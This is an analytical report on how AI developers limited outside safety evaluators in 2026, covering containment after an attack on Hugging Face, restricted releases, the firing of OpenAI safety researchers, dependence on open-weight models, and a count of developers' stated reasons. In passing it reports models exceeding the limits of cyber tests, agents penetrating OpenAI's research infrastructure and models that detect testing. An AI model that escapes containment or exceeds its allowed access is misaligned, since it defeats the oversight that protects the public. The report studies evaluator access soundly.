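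Outsiders may have started late, however. On 7 August OpenAI still described tests of Astra by government agencies and safety organisations as a future step. Even if those tests began on the next working day, the testers had at most 18 working days before the release, two fewer than the EU Code's benchmark. The new controls could have caused the delay, because OpenAI needed a safe way to share the model, but so could a tight release schedule.

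OpenAI had also begun monitoring Astra during evaluations, with a security response that could interrupt high-risk activity. That response could cut short a test of hacking ability, since such a test is meant to produce high-risk activity. Developers and testers can agree on exceptions, as OpenAI did when it switched off Astra's cyber classifiers for the British institute.

OpenAI still let two outside researchers work inside the company while it tightened containment, even in the weeks after the attack. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Under its security rules, OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used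 company devices that never left the building.

### Models that researchers cannot buy

Restricted releases most affect researchers who have no agreement with the developer, because they usually test whichever models are on sale. Developers chose some of these restrictions, and others came from the US government.

Anthropic made the first major decision of this kind in April 2026, when it declined to release Mythos publicly, Gizmodo reports. By mid-June it had widened access from about 50 organisations to more than 150, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Academics outside those organisations could not check the company's claims about the model, but the British institute did.

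Limiting the release of Mythos cut outside access if Anthropic would otherwise have launched it publicly, because it shut out thousands of potential testers. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model inside the company, the limited release gave outsiders more access.

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its most advanced models by foreign nationals, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). Anthropic then paused its latest models while it was still working to expand access. If the pause also applied to American customers, it went further than the order.

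Security specialists, including people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, complained in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive security research. The signatories were defending people who use models to find and repair software flaws, but their argument also applies to evaluators, who need much the same access to measure how well a model finds flaws.

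Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, saw no need to restrict Mythos yet but could imagine restricting later models that could do serious harm. He also distinguished between understanding a vulnerability and using it in an attack. On that view, the case for keeping researchers out depends on what a model can do in practice, which outside tests help to establish.

At least one foreign tester, the British institute, had access within about six weeks, and may never have lost it. Its test of 25 July involved models from OpenAI and another lab, and Mythos 5 was one of them, according to Anthropic's account. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get access until September. Neither case shows when foreign researchers without government backing got access.

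OpenAI's restriction on GPT-5.6 was much shorter. Independent researchers waited up to 13 days for access after the limited release on 26 June. It is less clear than with the June order whether the developer or the government wanted the restriction.

OpenAI restricted particular abilities in Astra and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities. Researchers who buy the model can try to get past its refusals, but the refusals keep them from seeing much of its hacking ability. Anthropic made a similar division between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

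The White House's September request to keep new models from the British institute was also a government decision. Nobody has confirmed who was responsible for the institute's earlier exclusion from Mythos 5.1.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni said OpenAI gave contact with outside evaluators as the reason. Korbak, who was METR's contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, wrote that he was fired "because of the way I communicated with METR" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He said OpenAI told him this verbally and put nothing in writing.

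Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. Wang gave a different reason, saying OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had received that access for work and had asked the company to remove it.

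*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a detailed Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about Astra's design. The company suspected the three researchers of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Investigators saw that some of them had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. Greenblatt had worked on the Hugging Face investigation under a contract with METR, so Korbak had a work reason to talk to him. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press, and the three deny sharing any outside the company.

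OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in their public letter. It has not specified what information they mishandled. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

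OpenAI's first statement listed work with an external evaluation organisation among the policy violations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI later told NPR that the mishandling went beyond such work. It therefore denies that contact with evaluators was the only reason for the firings, but its statements suggest that how the employees handled information during that contact was part of the reason.

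Whether the researchers shared anything confidential remains in dispute. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. OpenAI could reasonably object to conversations it couldn't check, even with someone who worked for an approved tester. Without the company's evidence or written reasons for the dismissals, outsiders can't tell whether it was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule or discouraging staff from helping evaluators.

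No testing organisation is known to have lost formal access because of the dismissals. The three dismissed employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. The effect on informal contact could be more serious. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but such fear is plausible after the sudden dismissals, and it would deprive assessors of information that no contract guarantees them.

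The Journal's report contains more direct evidence that confidentiality limited access. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property during the Hugging Face inquiry. Korbak worried at the time that METR would get too little access, and OpenAI allowed only a limited investigation.

Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI. This may make future limits easier to see, because Apollo could tell readers if restrictions had weakened its findings.

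### Does weight theft explain any of the cases?

None of these measures appears to have been adopted mainly to protect model weights from theft. The table sorts them by the kind of security each one served.

| Date in 2026 | Measure and who chose it | Access lost | Return of access | Kind of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview | Researchers outside selected organisations cannot test it | Wider by June, but still restricted | Containment |
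| June | US government restricts foreign use of Anthropic's top models | Foreign users, including potential testers | British institute by 25 July; ENISA in September | Containment |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 goes to trusted organisations first; government role unclear | Researchers without an agreement | By 9 July | Probably containment |
| 23 July | Anthropic halts external cyber tests | Cyber testers of unreleased models | By 31 August, with conditions | Containment |
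| 28 to 29 July | British institute and Irregular stop their own tests | Their cyber tests of OpenAI models | Both tested Astra before 3 September | Containment |
| September | OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber features | Researchers using the public version | No general return known | Containment |
| September | White House asks labs to keep new models from the British institute | The institute's early access | October | Containment, with a claim to American priority |
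| About 1 October | OpenAI dismisses three researchers | No documented formal loss; possible loss of informal contact | New agreements in November | Confidentiality |

The halt to Anthropic's cyber tests is hard to explain as a defense against weight theft. The evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no connection to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. Testers reach the model through its API, so closing their environment's internet connection protects other people's computers from the model but does little to protect the weights from theft.

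Containing models and securing their weights overlap more inside a lab. Anthropic now worries about its models hacking their way out of its systems and about people stealing them, and OpenAI's agents penetrated the company's research infrastructure. Stronger isolation there could stop a model from escaping and make theft harder, but these measures mostly affected training and staff.

Dated events like these would miss some effects of weight security. A halt is easy to notice because testers lose access they already had, but private testers seldom had access to the internals of closed models. If a lab has always refused such access to protect its weights, there is no date on which it cut anyone off.

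## How far does independent research depend on open-weight models?

Research on a model's inner workings depends almost entirely on open-weight models, because no leading developer lets the public look inside a closed one. Research on how models behave depends on them much less, since an API is usually enough. This dependence predates the tighter security, because the labs began withholding weights years earlier. Tighter security may have increased it in 2026, when safeguards on new closed models started to block some outside safety work.

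### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability researchers often look for a pattern in a model's activations that seems to represent something, then change the pattern and see whether the output changes as they predicted. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. Two researchers found the part of the model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used English sentences to find a direction in that part's activations, and when they shifted the activations for Spanish sentences along it, the Spanish verbs switched between singular and plural. The experiment required access to the model's activations, which an API that returns only text does not provide.

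Gradient-based attacks also need the weights. A gradient shows how much each small change to a prompt would raise or lower the chance of a particular answer. An attacker can use it, rather than trial and error, to build a string of odd characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Defenders also use gradients, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists among the ways to find hidden backdoors.

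Some developers offer fine-tuning through an API but restrict how it can be used. Their rules may forbid, for example, the data a researcher needs to train a model to lie in order to test a lie detector. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that among the studies it assessed that fine-tuned or examined models, most needed the weights.

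Exact replication is hard without weights because developers change and retire their models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. By contrast, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) describes a team rerunning an earlier interpretability study on the same GPT-2 and Pythia weights, then trying it on the newer Llama 3.1.

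| Research aim | Text-only API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a behaviour can occur | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how often it occurs | Only for the version running that day | Yes, and others can repeat it |
| Attack a model using gradients | No | Yes |
| Fine-tune without restrictions | No | Yes |
| Explain a behaviour from the internals | No | Often, though it may also require the training data |

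A better API could let researchers do more of this work without open weights. Tlaie and Farrell describe an arrangement in which researchers run whatever analysis they like on a model without being able to copy it. Interpretability researchers therefore need weights mainly because developers don't offer the public such a service. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* concluded in 2023 that sending prompts was enough for many behavioural tests, but warned that it might not be for future models.

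### Which models researchers use

The best count, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), covers all of science. It searched 21 million articles for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. In validation, the classifier for use was right 89% of the time.

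In the first half of 2026, about 72% of the papers used at least one family of open-weight models. The share was 44% among papers that used a single model family and 87% among those that used several. Of the papers that used several, 65% used OpenAI's GPT models, 62% used Alibaba's Qwen, and 41% used Meta's Llama, down from 59% in 2024. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open model, so the growth in open-model use partly reflects who is writing the papers and which models are popular in their country.

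These figures overstate how much researchers need weights, because many papers use an open model the same way they would use a closed one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), for example, tested three closed and three open models, all through online services.

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 papers, published up to July 2025, on grammatical knowledge in language models. Four models that anyone can download (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT), all from 2018 or 2019, supplied 62% of the results. Researchers like them partly because they are small and well understood, so some of this work would have used them even if newer models had been accessible. The review also includes many studies that look only at outputs. There appears to be no comparable count for safety research or for interpretability as a whole.

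Two other safety papers from 2026 used both open and closed models. *aiXamine* tested 121 models, all as black boxes. For *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, researchers ran open models on eight of their own graphics processors and reached GPT, Claude and Gemini through 200,000 API calls. They left the developers' default safety settings on. All three papers compare open and closed models, so they cannot show how common either kind is in safety research.

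### Testing without permission

In 2025 Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders, a technique for breaking a model's computation into steps that people can follow, and used it on its own Claude models. Outsiders could not check that work on Claude, but they could check the technique on open models, and Anthropic released software for tracing computations in them. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested whether transcoders trained on GPT-2 Small recovered a mechanism that earlier work had explained, which the model uses to judge which of two numbers is greater. GPT-2 is one of the few models suited to this kind of check, because its workings are partly known.

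METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement. Open weights also let METR avoid having its test questions logged, a practice that worried the British institute. According to *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, METR takes care to run Chinese open models through third-party hosts, so its private tasks need not reach the developer. But a host may run the model less well than its developer would.

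OpenAI's gpt-oss is the closest outsiders can get to inside access to an OpenAI product. Before its release, they could only review OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments, but now anyone with enough hardware and skill can run their own. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), researchers attacked the larger version running as an agent. Direct harmful requests succeeded 70% of the time, and indirect attacks 33%. The model was much less safe than GPT-5.2 running in the same agent software.

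Even so, gpt-oss has not become a standard research model. By Dunivin's count, about 4% of papers in the first half of 2026 used it.

### How far open models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The open models scored an average of 8 points lower on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

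The four-month estimate of the lag between open and closed models is probably too low. It rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and that labs do not always release their best models. The LessWrong post suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half, which would make the lag closer to eight months.

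Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

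| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and is for GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so it does not show that the cyber gap widened again after the summer. The American centre, CAISI, similarly judged that the earlier model, GLM-5.2, probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open model at its release but was still well behind the best closed American models.

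Researchers face a longer delay than any of these numbers, because they also need time to study the open model. Suppose a closed model comes out in January and an open model matches it in May. An interpretability team that needs three months to study the open model finishes in August, when the closed one is seven months old and its developer may have replaced it. This work can improve the methods for testing the next closed model, but it comes too late to inform the January release.

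An average lag also hides sudden jumps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat them. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in several attempts. That summer, researchers had no open model as capable of hacking as Mythos Preview whose internals they could study.

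### Which findings carry over to closed models?

Among the results of research on open models, methods carry over best to closed ones. Tlaie and Farrell cite sparse autoencoders, which pick out recognisable concepts in a model's activations, as a technique that worked when researchers scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product. Proofs that something is possible also carry over in part. If researchers show that a certain kind of training makes an open model hide its mistakes, every developer using similar training has reason to check for the same problem. Some attack prompts found using gradients on open models have also worked on closed products, though developers can block known prompts.

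Safety violation rates measured on open-weight models are a poor guide to the rates of closed models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares how often 72 models broke safety rules when put in charge of a care robot. The median violation rate was 72.8% for open models and 23.7% for closed ones. Anyone who had tested only the open models and assumed the closed ones were similar would have overestimated the closed models' median rate about threefold.

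The difference comes only partly from openness. GPT-3.5, an older closed model, had a violation rate of 93.3%, so recent safety training probably matters a good deal. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a closed product may include filters, hidden instructions and other software, and outsiders can't tell whether the model or one of these additions prevented a harmful answer. A low violation rate for a closed product may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would behave without its filters.

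Findings about whether models can detect that they are being tested are especially hard to transfer from open models to closed ones. Researchers can learn little about a closed model that detects tests by studying a less capable open model that never does. To find out whether a mechanism exists in Claude or GPT, someone has to examine the internals of those models, and so far mostly the developers' own staff have done so.

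### Did security close the weights?

OpenAI was selling access to its models without publishing the weights before labs tightened security between 2024 and 2026. Epoch lists a GPT-3.5 model from March 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023 as available only through an API. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3 that way in 2020, it said that sales would pay for its research, that few outsiders could afford to run such large models, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. In 2023 it cited competition as one reason for keeping GPT-4's architecture secret, and publishing the weights would have revealed the architecture.

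Misuse is the only one of these reasons that concerns security, and it falls under containment. Protection against theft cannot explain why a lab first decided to withhold its weights, because the lab needs to guard them only once it has made that decision. But a lab that has spent heavily on protecting its weights is less likely to relax the decision by sharing them with a university.

Security concerns may have contributed to Meta's decision to withhold the weights of its latest flagship model. After its first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta continued to publish weights for anyone to download, up to Llama 4. But in April 2026 it released its new flagship, Muse Spark, only through an API. Mark Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. That was an argument for containment,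 but Meta also had a commercial reason to sell access to a model that could compete with the best. The timing doesn't show how much each motive mattered, and one closed flagship doesn't mean that Meta has given up publishing weights.

Alibaba made a similar choice. It published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but offered only API access to the bigger Qwen3-Max that September and to Qwen 3.6 Plus in 2026. Epoch's list doesn't include either company's reasons.

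Tighter security has evidently not stopped developers from releasing weaker models openly. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, while it was tightening its internal security, and Google released the open Gemma 4 in April 2026. Both labs kept their strongest models closed. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss scored 9 points below GPT-5, which came out two days later, and about level with a small OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025.

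### Is the gap between insiders and outsiders growing?

Lab employees can use models that nobody outside has seen, so the lag between open and closed models doesn't settle the question. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay posted on LessWrong in mid-2026, argues that outsiders will fall further behind. The author expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and says the same delay will matter more as progress speeds up.

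The essay illustrates this with a forecast of how much AI will accelerate software research. In this forecast, insiders in June 2028 work 2.8 times faster than they would without AI, and outsiders with models three months older work about twice as fast. By February 2029, the speedup is 84 times for insiders and 9 times for outsiders. The author expects these numbers to exaggerate the gap, since outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less. The numbers also assume explosive progress. Without it, a three-month delay remains a modest handicap.

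One commenter on the essay doubted that labs would keep their best models to themselves, because they need the revenue. The author saw perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last on general sale, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. Another commenter distinguished using AI to speed up research from studying the AI itself. For studying the AI, fine-tuning and access to internals matter more than having the newest model. This commenter was fairly optimistic about both, arguing that labs will come to trust their own employees less, build safer tools for them, and then find it cheaper to extend those tools to outsiders.

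The author had heard no complaints from outside safety researchers and did not expect safeguards to widen the gap much, but several commenters then reported problems. One wrote that cyber safeguards had become "a huge issue" for their group's work on AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they cannot be trusted. Another, who works on long-term strategy, said that Anthropic's Claude Fable often refused to help with ordinary research documents. A third said Apollo had no access to Fable without its strict limits on AI research. These accounts are few and self-selected, but they describe a containment measure obstructing independent safety work.

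Researchers can avoid many such refusals by using open models. AISI reported that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of these models, and that it overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. In October 2026, Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model with strict cyber filters might well have refused. Tighter safeguards on closed models could therefore push researchers towards open models even for behavioural work that they used to do through an API.

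Some outsiders had better access in the past. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a LessWrong post, reports that OpenAI let several academics fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023. A commenter on the newer essay recalled that OpenAI also quite freely shared an early version of GPT-4 that lacked its later training. Another commenter thought that sharing an unreleased model might now need government approval. However, OpenAI had opened one form of fine-tuning to any customer by July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

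According to the same survey, Anthropic's programme for outside researchers gives them $1,000 in API credits, sometimes more, under the usual rules on use. That pays for many short prompts but little agent research. AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 per run with Opus 4.6, so $1,000 would buy 11 runs, just enough for the ten that AISI gave each model. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 per run, the same sum would buy about 840 runs. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) adds that developers may suspend researchers' accounts for breaking their terms of service and that few developers have a proper appeals process.

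Programmes that lift safeguards for approved users could help independent researchers more than credits would. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for cybersecurity work, but a commenter who pointed this out had seen no equivalent for the limits on AI research.

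## What reasons have developers given for limiting access?

Developers have given no public reason for about half of the documented limits on outside testers. When they explain a limit, they usually cite confidential information. No developer has named theft of its weights as the reason for any of these limits, although some agreements mention "security" in general terms.

### The developers' case

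The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, sets out the labs' joint position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices that members use or have considered. According to the report, assessors should receive only the minimum information they need, and developers should protect training data and model weights. Assessors should also show that they can handle privileged access responsibly before they get it.

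That last demand is reasonable, because testers are targets too. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole an API key for public models and a later one in which attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. If the stolen key had given access to an unreleased helpful-only model, the thief could have misused the model but not copied its weights. The incidents therefore support the case for containment much better than the case for weight security.

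The tests can also do harm. OpenAI notes that some outside cyber tests lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and in July 2026 models went beyond the limits of such tests at two of its partners.

Confidentiality is a broader worry. In 2024, AI Lab Watch, a blog about the labs' safety practices, listed what could leak when a developer shares a model early: release dates, product features, the model's capabilities, and demonstrations of it misbehaving. A competitor could profit from knowing a release date or a new feature. A leaked demonstration would mainly embarrass the developer, and the public might benefit from seeing it.

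By late 2026 more money was at stake. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Both companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, so losing a trade secret could be very expensive. An alarming safety report before a listing could also be expensive, which gives them a less defensible reason to want the same controls.

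Developers also argue for giving access late. The Forum considers open-ended tests most valuable on models that are about to launch or already in use, since results from earlier versions may reflect quirks of development. A tester could spend two weeks documenting a weakness that the developer removes before release. This argument is fair for products, but it doesn't apply to the risks of a model the company already uses internally.

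According to the Forum, repeating a developer's tests also takes substantial time and computing power, and some tests depend on infrastructure that the developer cannot securely share. It adds that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

Anthropic had made a similar point about its early work with METR, which it said required "significant science and engineering support on our end". AI Lab Watch complained that Anthropic had never explained why. It did not see why sharing a model through an API would be difficult, even a version without filters or training to refuse harmful requests. Both may be right, since opening an API account takes little effort, but METR's later evaluations also depended on answers that took the developer's staff time to provide.

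The Forum's report leaves most decisions to the developer. It suggests that an ordinary version of a model may be enough for an open-ended test, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". SecureBio's DNA-screening test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that this understates the need for versions with limited safety training.

### Forty-six limits

The table counts a limit once for each tester and each model or programme. A "short window" is ten working days or fewer before release, at most half of what the EU Code describes as appropriate. "Cost" covers staff, computing and practical difficulty. "None" means the published accounts contain no explanation, though a developer may have given the tester one privately.

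The table omits limits that governments imposed or testers chose. It also omits decisions that affect all outsiders, such as restricted releases, and complaints that only critics have made, such as the lack of access to OpenAI's Slack. Some details of the embedded programmes come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), which matches the other accounts of Apollo's terms.

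| Model or programme | Tester | Limit | Count | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models after Claude 2, to 2024 | METR | No early access | 1 | Cost | Anthropic, in AI Lab Watch |
| Claude 3 | British institute | No access before release | 1 | Cost | Jack Clark, in the AI Safety Newsletter |
| OpenAI models after GPT-4, to 2024 | METR | No early access | 1 | None | AI Lab Watch |
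| Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro | Outside groups | Safety-trained versions only; no fine-tuning | 4 | None | AI Lab Watch |
| o1-mini, o1-preview, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Short window | 4 | None | Chen |
| GPT-5 | Prompt-injection testers | Short window | 1 | None | Chen |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Short window | 1 | None | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | British institute; Apollo | Short window | 2 | Schedule | Anthropic, in Chen |
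| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | British institute; US centre | Short window | 4 | None | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | Short window | 1 | None | Chen |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Short window | 1 | None | METR |
| gpt-oss | Outside reviewers | Could not run the fine-tuning experiments | 1 | Cost | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | OpenAI approves the text | 3 | Confidentiality | METR |
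| Frontier Risk Report | METR | Companies redact their own information | 1 | Confidentiality | METR |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, 2026 | Outside cyber testers | Tests halted; later, no internet by default | 2 | Containment | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face inquiry | METR and Redwood | Could not query the main model | 1 | Containment | OpenAI, in METR's report |
| Hugging Face inquiry | METR and Redwood | Narrow scope; 30 quotations at most; training details removed | 3 | Confidentiality | OpenAI, in METR's report and the Wall Street Journal |
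| Hugging Face inquiry | METR and Redwood | Two days planned; incomplete transcripts at first | 2 | None | Reuters |
| Mythos 5.1 | British institute | No access before release | 1 | None | The Next Web |
| Embedding at Anthropic | METR | Architecture and some records off limits; redactions | 2 | Confidentiality | Inferred from the excluded records; Reuters |
| Anthropic's August risk report | SecureBio | Anthropic approves publication | 1 | Confidentiality | Reuters |
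| Embedding at OpenAI | Apollo | OpenAI may withhold information | 1 | Security of an unspecified kind; confidentiality; cost | Apollo, in Mother Jones |
| Embedding at OpenAI | Apollo | OpenAI may redact evidence | 1 | Confidentiality | Apollo, in Mowshowitz |
| Embedding at OpenAI | Apollo | Approved staff only; agreed models and periods only | 2 | None | UA.News |
| Embedding at OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI vets each team member | 1 | Security of an unspecified kind; confidentiality | Transluce |
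| Embedding at OpenAI | Transluce | Approved models, documents and staff only | 1 | None | Mother Jones |
| Embedding at OpenAI | Transluce | No published results on internal-only models | 1 | Confidentiality | OpenAI's general policy, in Reuters |
| Embedding at OpenAI | METR | One training run only | 1 | None | OpenAI, in Mowshowitz |

Several of these labels go beyond what the developers said. Anthropic called the notice for Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short", which acknowledged a tight schedule but did not explain it. Its remark about engineering support described past work with METR, and Anthropic did not say that this was why METR did not get later models. OpenAI said the main model in the Hugging Face attack was deactivated and encrypted. This is classed here as containment because that is the obvious purpose.

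SecureBio's case is the hardest to classify because Anthropic's stated reason fits none of the table's labels. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. The case's classification in the table is based instead on Reuters' two sources, who attributed the companies' wish for control to fear of exposing trade secrets.

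### How much depends on the word "security"

In the first count, only theft and containment qualify as security, though it also includes the two agreements that mention security without specifying the kind. The second count also includes confidentiality.

| Limits counted | Total | Theft or containment | With confidentiality added | No stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 5 (11%) | 17 (37%) | 24 (52%) |
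| Only those with a stated reason | 22 | 5 (23%) | 17 (77%) | 0 |
| All except controls on publication | 36 | 5 (14%) | 7 (19%) | 24 (67%) |

Counting confidentiality as a security reason more than triples security's share of the limits that developers explained, from a minority to about three-quarters. The same table could therefore support the claim that security accounts for most of the explained limits or the claim that it accounts for few of them.

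Most of the difference comes from ten controls on what testers may publish. Without them, counting confidentiality as a security reason raises the number of security cases only from five to seven out of 36. Developers therefore cite secrecy much more often for limits on what testers can publish than for limits on what they can examine.

Counting the doubtful cases differently would not change this much. The narrow count would fall to three if the two unspecified mentions of security referred only to protecting trade secrets. It would rise to seven out of 48, or 15%, if the table included the restricted releases of Mythos Preview and of Astra's cyber features.

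Developers who cite intellectual property may also be concerned about weight theft. The Frontier Model Forum describes weights as "sensitive intellectual property", so when OpenAI reserves the right to withhold information for "IP protection", it could mean its weights as well as its training methods. The agreement does not distinguish between the two, so the table cannot separate them.

Half of the 24 unexplained limits are short testing windows. The only short windows with any explanation are the two for Sonnet 4.5, and that explanation concerns the schedule.

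These percentages cover only what developers and testers have disclosed. OpenAI accounts for 25 of the 46 limits, partly because its testers and the press have published so much about the testers' terms. Meta appears only as a participant in the Frontier Risk Report, and xAI does not appear at all. A developer that never let testers in, or never let them describe their terms, would look better in this table than OpenAI does.

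### Why a stated reason proves little about motive

A single clause can cover many motives for limiting access. The Mother Jones report quotes Apollo's announcement, which says OpenAI may withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Almost any internal document could qualify under one of these grounds. OpenAI doesn't have to choose a ground until Apollo requests something, and by then it knows whether the document is embarrassing.

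OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable. This promise is useful, but a record of a model deceiving its overseers might be unfavourable and also contain many details about training. If OpenAI said it was withholding the record to protect its intellectual property, Apollo would have trouble showing that this was not the real reason.

According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's two reports will list the questions it could not assess, and Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Readers may therefore learn that a restriction mattered, even if they never learn why OpenAI imposed it.

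The three dismissals at OpenAI are an extreme case, and the company's reason for them is disputed. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, while Balesni, quoted by KJZZ, called the firings "pretextual". Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that all three had recently voiced alarm in public. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. Their criticism gives OpenAI another possible motive but doesn't show that its stated reason was false.

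A developer's motives are easier to judge from what it does than from what it says. A stated reason for limiting access is more credible if the limit would reduce the risk the developer cites, if the developer keeps the limit under pressure while that risk lasts, and if the limit doesn't just follow the product launch schedule.

### Would the limit reduce the risk?

The containment cases do well on this check. If an outside test environment might let a model onto the internet, halting tests there removes that danger. The model from the Hugging Face attack could not attack anyone once it was deactivated, and OpenAI said its own researchers had also lost access to it. If the restriction had been meant only to keep outsiders from learning something, OpenAI's staff would probably have kept their access.

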